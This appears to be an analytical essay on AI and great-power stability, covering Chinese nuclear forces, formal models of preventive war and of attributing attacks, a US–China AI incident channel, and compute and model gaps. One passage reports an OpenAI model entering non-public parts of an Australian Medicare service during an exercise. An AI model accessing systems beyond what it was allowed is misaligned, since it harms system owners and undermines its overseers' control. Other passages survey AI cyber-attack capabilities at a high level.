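*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, compared with 243 in 1985. Washington and Moscow have made deep cuts since then, so China's stockpile has grown from about 1 percent of the American one to about a sixth. China would have to add about 13 percent a year to reach the 1,000 warheads the Pentagon expects by 2030, but Kristensen and Korda's estimate rose only from about 600 to 620 during 2025.

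China has built around 320 new missile silos in its northern deserts since 2020. Counting these, it has 475 launchers for missiles that could reach the continental United States, and over 300 of those launchers may already have missiles assigned. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos, though commercial satellite images have not shown loading on that scale.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese-language sources that China's nuclear force has always depended on which country its leaders saw as the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. China stopped building once it thought it could hit Soviet cities, although it had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main enemy, and they set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16.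 According to Zhang, they mainly feared that American weapons could destroy much of China's force and missile defences could stop the rest. This is the combination in the bottom row of the table, and it worried Chinese leaders well before anyone could use advanced AI to improve either the weapons or the defences.

China's nuclear policy and practices have changed less than its forces. It still promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and it stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have deployed up to 34 warheads. In a surprise attack, the number of storage sites could therefore matter more than the number of warheads. For example, if China kept all its warheads at seven sites, and each site had an independent 10 percent chance of surviving, the chance that any warheads survived would be only 52 percent.

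Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would more likely follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to fit warheads to missiles and disperse them. In their view, no enemy could then completely prevent China from retaliating. China also appears to be preparing to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. That would make its silos much less vulnerable, but would leave its leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

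During the Cold War, China relied on its enemies' doubt that they could destroy all its nuclear weapons. It is now much closer to being sure it could retaliate, even against the United States. China's experience in the 1970s is therefore a better guide to North Korea's position today than to China's.

### Preventive war and mistaken fears

Secure arsenals discourage preventive war by increasing the losses it would cause, c and k in the commitment-problem inequality, p − δp′ > (1 − δ) + c + δk. When δ is 0.9 and both losses are only 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.29, so a large fall in a state's chance of winning can cause a war.

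If both countries have secure nuclear arsenals and war would cost each of them nine-tenths of what is at stake, the right-hand side becomes 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.81. The left-hand side can never be more than 1, even if a state that is certain to win today is certain to lose tomorrow. No shift in power, however large or sudden, would therefore make preventive war worthwhile. Even if war cost each side only half of what is at stake, the right-hand side would be 1.05, still above 1.

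The rising state's nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to attack now. The declining state has nuclear weapons too, so attacking it would still be very dangerous once it has fallen behind. It can therefore expect to keep most of what it has even if it could no longer win a war, which gives it less to fear from its rival's AI lead.

This protection weakens if a government believes it can disarm its enemy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a successful first strike must be worth before it is worth attempting:

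V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the strike itself. If I is negligible, a government with a 50 percent chance of success would attack only if success were worth more than D. With a 90 percent chance, it would attack if success were worth more than a ninth of D. In the inequality, a 90 percent chance would cut an expected cost of 0.9 to 0.09. If both sides had such confidence in their first strikes, they would expect the cost of war to be about as low as in the original example, and large shifts in power could again cause war.

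Such confidence could be mistaken, and so could the fear that a rival will soon be justified in having it. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of the collection edited by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AI affect stability more than its actual rate of progress does. The editors conclude that fear of a rival gaining a first-strike ability could lead a government to attack even if that ability is "a technical fantasy".

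In the model, a full-scale war would still be a bad choice for a frightened government while its rival could retaliate. A limited attack on data centres or researchers might look much safer. Mueller thinks some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, although nobody can be sure in advance where that limit is.

Fearon doubts that leaders would plan a nuclear first strike in peacetime. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to use their weapons.

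During the Cold War, fear of losing the ability to retaliate did not lead to an attack. When President Ronald Reagan announced a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles in 1983, Soviet leaders, already worried that their forces were vulnerable, responded with protests and plans for countermeasures. But they had years to prepare and nearly 40,000 warheads. A government with a few dozen warheads that thought its rival was months from a breakthrough might be less patient.

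### AI powers without nuclear weapons

The United States and China lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons, but a future AI power might not have them. Attacking it would risk only a conventional war, so in the model a sudden rise in its power could still provoke a preventive attack. A non-nuclear country with rapidly improving AI would be especially exposed, because it could frighten its neighbours before it could protect itself from them.

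A country's AI would give it some protection against invasion. Fearon expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because advancing troops have to cross ground where sensors and weapons can find them. But he is guessing, and drones can help attackers too, as they did when Azerbaijan conquered Nagorno-Karabakh. Better battlefield AI would do little against a nuclear threat.

Such a country could look for a nuclear ally. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would expand its arsenal and offered to extend its nuclear protection to the rest of Europe, according to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*. But the ally would have to risk its own cities, and if Healey was right, it takes much more to reassure a friend than to deter an enemy. The country could also build its own bomb, which Fearon thinks advanced AI might make easier,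 but its enemies might attack before it finished.

A non-nuclear AI power could also threaten a nuclear one. South Korea already plans to use conventional weapons against North Korea's nuclear forces in a war, and the Modern War Institute asks what would happen if AI greatly improved South Korea's ability to track those forces. North Korea's arsenal is small enough for better tracking to make a real difference. North Korea could respond by building more missiles or by relying on the automatic launch it threatened in 2022.

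## Knowing who attacked

A country that can retaliate still has to know who attacked it. Secure nuclear forces discourage attacks whose source is obvious, but they may do little to stop a rival that expects someone else to be blamed or the victim to mistake the attack for an accident.

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it. It involves three separate questions:

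1. Which machine or weapon did the damage?
2. Which person or group was operating it?
3. Which government, if any, was responsible?

The apparent origin of a cyberattack may not show who carried it out or whether a government was responsible. Hackers used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, but American authorities concluded that the hackers belonged to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes this case and one from 1998 in which no government was responsible. As the United States prepared for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, someone broke into American military networks through Abu Dhabi. Investigators suspected Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out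 to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### Why a nuclear attack was easier to trace

Few states could have carried out a nuclear attack during the Cold War. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb until Britain tested one in 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964, but in 1970 the two superpowers were still the only countries with intercontinental missiles. A missile fired from land also revealed where it came from. From the early 1970s American satellites could detect the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch, and radars could then track the missile's path.

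A bomb delivered by truck or ship would have had no visible launch, but its debris would have held clues to its origin. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive particles over the north Pacific, and scientists concluded from them that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Debris from China's first test in 1964 showed that the bomb used uranium, when American analysts had expected plutonium. Such analysis takes days, and investigators can identify a country only if they already know something about its nuclear material.

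Governments could also answer the third question in advance. In October 1962 Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, no matter who fired it or whether Moscow had given the order. He could say this because everyone knew the missiles were Soviet.

### The Cold War's hard cases

Early-warning systems sometimes reported attacks that had not happened. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a huge Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had probably mistaken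 sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. These false alarms were more dangerous because there was only one plausible attacker, so anyone who believed either warning would have had no doubt about who was responsible.

In September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel of scientists thought it was probably not a nuclear test, but many intelligence analysts disagreed and suspected Israel or South Africa. No government has admitted to conducting a test.

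Even when it was obvious which country had attacked, it could be unclear who had made the decision. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Soviet officers on the island had acted without Moscow's approval, but Kennedy's advisers thought Moscow had escalated deliberately.

Strategists also worried about catalytic war, a war between two powers that a third party sets off by design or accident. For example, a third country might fire one missile from a submarine and let the superpowers blame each other. This fear grew as more states acquired nuclear weapons. Three nuclear powers form three pairs, each with one outsider that could set off a war, which makes three combinations. Five powers form ten pairs with three outsiders each, or 30 combinations, and today's nine form 252. Most of these outsiders would have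 no motive, and many would lack the means. China, for example, had no missile submarine in service for most of the triangle's existence, so it would have struggled to disguise a launch.

China was still the obvious suspect, because it opposed both superpowers when the triangle formed. In July 1970 Soviet arms negotiators suggested that Moscow and Washington agree to act together against any third nuclear power that planned or carried out a "provocative" attack. The Nixon administration saw this as aimed at China and refused. In September 1971 the superpowers agreed only to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war.

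No catalytic nuclear war ever happened. Clear attribution probably helped the triangle survive, but it was never complete, so the superpowers also needed agreements to talk.

### Why attacks involving AI are harder to attribute

Sabotage of an AI project might not look like an attack. The Stuxnet worm made Iran's uranium centrifuges malfunction for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home. Cybersecurity researchers in Europe eventually found the worm. Large AI training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so if a saboteur corrupted some of the data, the victim might blame a bug.

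Investigators often try to recognise hackers by the servers they use, the systems they target and the style of their code. These clues are less helpful if many groups use the same AI model to write their code. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of who runs a downloaded copy, and someone who steals a closed model can use it just as privately. A government could also tell a model to imitate another country's hackers.

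AI agents can do damage that nobody ordered. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American model did the same to a Chinese military network, Beijing might correctly identify the machine and the company but wrongly conclude that Washington had ordered an attack, a mistake similar to the one Kennedy's advisers made about the U-2.

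AI can also cause a false alarm. Sources connected to the American military told CNN that the United States nearly moved to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 because of an AI error, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. The headline overstates the evidence, since intercepting one ship might not have led to war.

### Large attacks and small ones

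Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks victims could still tell who carried out a large attack. Nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few states could carry it out. A cyberattack or quiet sabotage might remain hidden, and threats of punishment will do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But Mueller says attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less, which makes them less attractive.

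Suppose an attack is worth B to the attacker, and the victim will identify and punish the attacker with probability q. To deter the attack, the punishment has to do the attacker more than B ÷ q in harm. If q is 90 percent, a punishment slightly larger than the gain is enough. If q is 20 percent, it has to be more than five times the gain. A government that relied on punishment alone would therefore have to threaten its harshest response to the attacks it was least likely to trace. Such a threat is hard to believe, and carrying it out could seriously harm an innocent country.

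Attacks that are easy to hide can still do serious damage, as Stuxnet showed. An AI project might lose months of work to a small change in its training data, and a saboteur who escapes blame can try again.

### More suspects, less certainty

Suppose investigators find a clue, such as a fragment of code, that fits the guilty party 90 percent of the time and any innocent one 20 percent of the time. They compare it with one suspect and it matches. If there are n equally likely suspects, the probability that this one is guilty is:

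0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2(n − 1))

Investigators can be 82 percent confident that a suspect who fits the clue is the attacker when there are two suspects, but only 53 percent confident when there are five, because more innocent parties could fit the clue by chance.

| Number of suspects | One matching clue | Two independent matching clues | One clue that fits innocent parties 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
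| 2 | 82% | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | 69% | 91% | 43% |
| 5 | 53% | 84% | 27% |
| 10 | 33% | 69% | 14% |

The last column shows what might happen if many countries used the same AI model. Their code would look more alike, so a match would be weaker evidence of who wrote it.

Investigators can do better by comparing the clue with every suspect. If it fits only one of five, their confidence that this suspect is guilty rises to 90 percent. But assuming the matches are independent, a clue of this quality would fit exactly one suspect only about 41 percent of the time.

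### Why one attacker makes others bolder

Baliga and colleagues asked how rivals would behave if they knew that the victim might blame someone else. Their model has one defender and any number of potential attackers:

1. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack. It alone knows how much it would gain.
2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who did it. The signal may be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker.
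3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

Retaliating is worth y to the defender if the target is guilty and y − 1, a loss, if the target is innocent, where y is between 0 and 1. The defender therefore retaliates only if it is at least 1 − y confident of a suspect's guilt. If y is 0.25, it needs to be at least 75 percent confident. With the clue above, it would then retaliate on a match if there were two suspects, but not if there were three.

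A country loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. It attacks if its gain is larger than the increase in its risk of retaliation from attacking. Only the increase matters, because a false alarm can lead the defender to retaliate against a country that has done nothing.

Suppose there are two suspects, A and B, and B starts attacking three times as often as A. A clue that fits A used to make the defender 82 percent confident that A was guilty. The same clue now makes it only 60 percent confident, because B was already the more likely attacker. The defender no longer retaliates against A on this evidence, so A has less to fear and may attack more often too. This can happen without the two countries cooperating or even communicating.

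Baliga and colleagues prove that in their model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others always attack at least as often as before. The attack on the Olympics fits this pattern, since North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. The US National Security Agency reports that Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to disguise their operations in the Middle East. These cases show that some countries try to shift blame to rivals who look more suspicious, but a few selected cases can't show how often countries reason this way.

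A defender therefore cannot deter each rival separately. The 2018 American defence strategy concentrated on China and Russia. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky argue that focusing on these two and hitting back hard after every cyberattack would tempt other adversaries to attack and risk punishing the wrong country. If other countries then attacked more often, China and Russia would come under less suspicion and could attack more safely too.

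Attackers in the model gain nothing when the defender punishes somebody else, but in a real triangle a third power might gain a lot from a war between its rivals. The model therefore probably understates the temptation to frame a rival, and so the danger of catalytic war.

### When better detection backfires

Baliga and colleagues find that better ways to attribute attacks can weaken deterrence, though Mueller calls them "unequivocally desirable". In one of their examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. The rest leave one of two traces. The first usually comes from an Israeli attack, and the second comes only from Saudi attacks. Iran retaliates when it finds either one. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half.

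Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but these leave the second trace. This has several consequences:

1. The second trace no longer proves that Saudi Arabia attacked, so Iran stops retaliating when it finds it.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity.
3. Because more Saudi attacks now leave the first trace as well, Iran's confidence that this trace means Israel drops below 75 percent.
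4. Iran stops retaliating against Israel, which then attacks at every opportunity too.

Iran now detects more attacks but punishes none of them.

Better evidence can also encourage attacks when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When an attack seems to come from North Korean servers but does not contain the snippet, American officials become less sure that North Korea did it and less willing to retaliate. With the numbers Baliga and colleagues chose, North Korea would attack at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

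These results hold only if the attackers know roughly how good the defender's detection is, so a secret improvement cannot hurt the defender. Some improvements help even if everyone knows about them, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks that are easy to trace. An AI power could therefore benefit from better monitoring of its data centres, but it should worry if the newly detected attacks seemed to come from the wrong country.

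The defender can also do better by committing to a policy in advance. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and restraint when it is not. This would leave some attacks unpunished, but responding forcefully to weak evidence would risk starting a conflict with an innocent country.

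### Replies to the attribution problem

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, does not need attribution. A government that expects to lose its AI project has less reason to pursue it, whoever might sabotage it. But they also say that early sabotage could warn a rival that it had crossed a line. The rival would miss the warning if it thought a cooling system had failed. If it recognised the sabotage but blamed the wrong country, it might retaliate against an uninvolved government. MAIM could perhaps stop a project without attribution, but it would need at least some attribution to avoid starting a wider conflict.

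Better forensics would help, and investigators often do identify the attacker eventually. After hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee's servers during the 2016 presidential election, suspicion first fell on a supposed lone Romanian called Guccifer 2.0. American authorities later identified Russian security agencies as the attackers. In the early 2000s, hackers stole army helicopter specifications and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter in break-ins called Titan Rain, but the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* puts this down to the difficulty of attribution.

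Waiting for better evidence does fairly little harm after a theft. With five suspects, a second independent clue as good as the first would raise the investigators' confidence from 53 to 84 percent. Waiting is much harder if an attack has disabled an early-warning system and may be the start of a nuclear strike. AI could speed up investigations, but it could also help attackers forge evidence.

### The US–China incident channel

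Governments can also reduce mistakes by talking to each other. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because ordinary diplomacy had been too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. Lawfare recounts that Soviet diplomats in Washington had depended on a telegraph runner to deliver messages.

The United States and China are trying something similar for AI. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Six days later, after a summit in Washington between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Bessent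 said the wider AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Neither government had publicly reported using it. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could still misread a technical event as an attack.

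China has also been slow to answer in past crises, including three described by War on the Rocks. After the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, and then ignored them. These delays did not lead to fighting, but a cyber incident involving AI agents could spread much further in 12 hours than a collision between two aircraft.

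Regular use might make the channel more dependable. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that American and Chinese officials can sustain talks about shared risks when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both see some value in taking part. Their model is an agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends that the two countries routinely exchange technical information between emergencies, without binding commitments.

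The channel would be more useful for explaining accidents than for identifying a deliberate attacker. Guilty and innocent governments would both deny an attack, so a denial is almost useless as evidence. Computer logs or samples of malicious code would be more useful if the other side could check them. A government would also be more believable if it reported its own runaway AI agent before the victim noticed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

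*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also recommends limiting the channel to the two countries, because they lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. Washington and Beijing could then compare evidence if they suspected a third party of trying to set them against each other. But an excluded country, such as Russia, could not use the channel to answer an accusation, and might fear that the other two would agree to blame it.

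## Which states count as powers, and how that changes

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out every other government. People who describe the Cold War as a triangle similarly leave out Britain, France, Israel and India, although by 1974 each had nuclear weapons or had tested a nuclear device.

A state belongs to a strategic group if the other members must consider its choices when making their own most important decisions. Owning a powerful weapon may help a state become a member, but it isn't enough. A practical test is whether any other member would change its plans if the state switched sides.

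### Why the triangle stayed at three

The size of a state's nuclear arsenal did not decide whether it belonged to the Cold War triangle. By that measure, only the United States and the Soviet Union would have qualified. Even in 2005, the United States and Russia still held 95 percent of the world's nuclear weapons (Vaynman and Williams, 2005, *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now*). China was the third member, although Britain had a larger arsenal for most of the triangle's existence.

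China belonged to the triangle because it could change sides, and did. After China quarrelled with Moscow, the Soviet Union kept roughly forty army divisions near the Chinese border that it could not use in Europe. Britain belonged firmly to the American alliance and put its warheads on missiles bought from the United States. France was more independent and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, but it stayed in the alliance and nobody expected it to fight on Moscow's side. Israel never admitted to having nuclear weapons. India exploded one device in 1974 and did not test again until 1998. Both countries mattered a great deal to their neighbours but could do little to alter relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

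Moscow did take some account of the smaller arsenals. In December 1982 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to cut his medium-range missiles in Europe to 162, the number he said Britain and France had between them. Washington refused to count its allies' missiles. Andropov was treating British and French weapons as an addition to American strength, rather than treating Britain and France as powers that might act independently.

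Building a bomb was also slow and expensive. The hardest part was making enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the United States spent more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget of about $2 billion on the plants that did this. Britain first tested a bomb almost six years after deciding to build one in January 1947, and China took almost ten years. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the continental United States until 1981. The existing powers also made it harder for other states to get the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised only the five states that had tested by then as nuclear powers, and after India's test the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls.

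The United States and the Soviet Union at first adjusted badly to China's arrival as a power. Both considered attacking its nuclear programme. In 1967 McNamara announced a missile defence system aimed mainly at China, in the same speech in which he explained why defences against the Soviet Union would be pointless. Nixon visited China more than seven years after its first nuclear test.

The triangle's membership looks stable partly because people usually date the triangle from 1969. A history that began in 1964 would include China becoming a nuclear power and the war scare that followed. Membership did stay stable for two decades after 1969, but the Cold War offers little reassurance about what happens when a new member arrives.

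### What another member changes

If every relationship is either friendly or hostile, *n* powers have n(n − 1)/2 relationships and 2 raised to that number of possible patterns.

| Powers | Two-way relationships | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 |

Dittmer's four types cover all eight patterns of friendship and enmity among three powers. All three can be friends, or all three can be enemies. Any one of them can be the pivot between two rivals, which gives three more patterns, or the outsider facing two partners, which gives another three. With five powers, no official could plan for every pattern.

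Most of the 1,024 patterns would probably never occur. If five powers always formed either one friendly group or two hostile camps, there would be only 16 patterns. A state that always copies its ally's friendships adds no new patterns, which is why Britain and France complicated the triangle so little. A fourth power that made its own choices would add three relationships, each of which could be friendly or hostile.

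A new power can also upset agreements among existing ones. Two rivals may both feel safe with equal forces, but three cannot each match the other two combined. If their strengths are a, b and c, the first two would need a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2c, which is possible only if the third power has no strength at all. Secure retaliation eases the problem because a country that has it does not need to match its rivals' forces, but nothing equally reliable exists yet for AI.

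The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how this can happen. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China never joined the treaty, and it built many such missiles. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it mainly cited Russian cheating, but President Trump also complained that China was free to build missiles that the United States could not.

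The test ban of 1963 was more successful. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China and France refused to sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980, but the ban survived. Its members could still test underground, so they gave up little by complying, whatever China did.

Countries that agreed to slow frontier AI would give up much more. If Washington and Beijing stopped improving their best models for a year, a country twelve months behind would catch up if it kept its pace. The danger is probably smaller than that at present, because followers learn a good deal from the leaders and would slow down too. The two leaders would also keep most of the world's chips, so they could restart from a strong position. But the longer the pause lasted, the more it would depend on countries that had never agreed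 to it.

### How far behind the followers are

Several organisations estimate how many months a follower takes to match the best available American models. They include Epoch AI and two government bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro on a range of tasks, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Companies publish the parameters of open-weight models but not those of closed ones.

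| Comparison | Estimated by | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models at cyber tasks, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

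The estimates cover different periods and tasks, so they don't really contradict each other. They all put the 2026 gap at well under a year. The real gap may be larger, because American companies have stronger models they have not released.

A single impressive result can hide the gap between American and Chinese models. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the race as reset overnight. A week later, the two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 problems that involved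 exploiting flaws in a browser's software, the best American models took full control in 20 on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026, is closer. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it is the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model released in June, at attacking better-defended simulated networks. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

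American companies also release open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 in April 2026. On Epoch AI's index for comparing models, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released eight months later, scores about 152. Epoch describes an 8-point gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### What a downloaded or stolen model is worth

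Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit in the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Almost any government could afford those chips, whereas no nuclear power ever made anything comparable available to the world.

Downloading a model gives a government a decent minimum level of ability, which could make it a more dangerous opponent in cyberspace and a less dependent customer. But it does not make the government an AI power. Its rivals can run the same model, and those with more chips can run far more copies. The government also depends on a foreign company for the next version.

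Followers can also copy a closed model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic. Copying would help explain how Chinese companies keep up with so little computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But a company that relies on distillation has trouble overtaking the model it copies, and it can't copy the leader's best model if the leader stops offering it to the public.

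Stealing the model itself would be quicker. Soviet spies obtained detailed designs of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium, and did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who stole a frontier model could use it as soon as they had enough chips. The thief would catch up, but would soon fall behind again without the research staff and computing power to improve the model.

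### Who has the computing power

Computing power is much more concentrated than good models are. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* cites Epoch AI figures showing that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Epoch AI adds that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, now play marginal roles.

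Newer estimates, based on different measures, give China a smaller share. Epoch AI's customs-based figures are 72 percent for the United States, about 10 percent for China and 18 percent for everyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. Epoch AI also found that five of those American companies owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

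The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may be a large omission. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 Nvidia H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million, which would give China roughly 12 percent.

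China is trying to make its own chips, but it is short of memory and its designs are slower. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as the Chinese company Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's computing output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

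It is hard to see where a third AI power would come from. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5 percent, and all other countries except the United States 11 percent. A country with a fraction of that 11 percent could train a good specialised model but would struggle to keep up with general ones.

### Falling out of the group

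A nuclear power could stop building weapons and still be a nuclear power twenty years later. No member of the strategic triangle dropped out because its weapons had become obsolete, and the Soviet Union left only when it dissolved.

An AI power has to keep spending to remain one. If the average gap between open and closed models stayed at four months, an open model would match a company's model about four months after the company stopped improving it. The company's country could then download the open model for free, so the country would not fall all the way back to where it started, but it would have lost its lead. If it had also stopped buying chips, it would have to run the open model on a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

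A break in the supply of chips is the most likely reason for a state to suddenly stop being an AI power. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war over the island would hurt both AI powers, though perhaps not equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

The United States already restricts chip exports to hold China back, but its policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 it began allowing case-by-case sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a million would increase China's total of 2 million by roughly half. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give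 it more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. A single US licensing decision could therefore change China's position as much as years of Chinese investment.

Chinese companies may now be falling further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months and attributes it partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That would still be within the range Epoch has measured since 2023.

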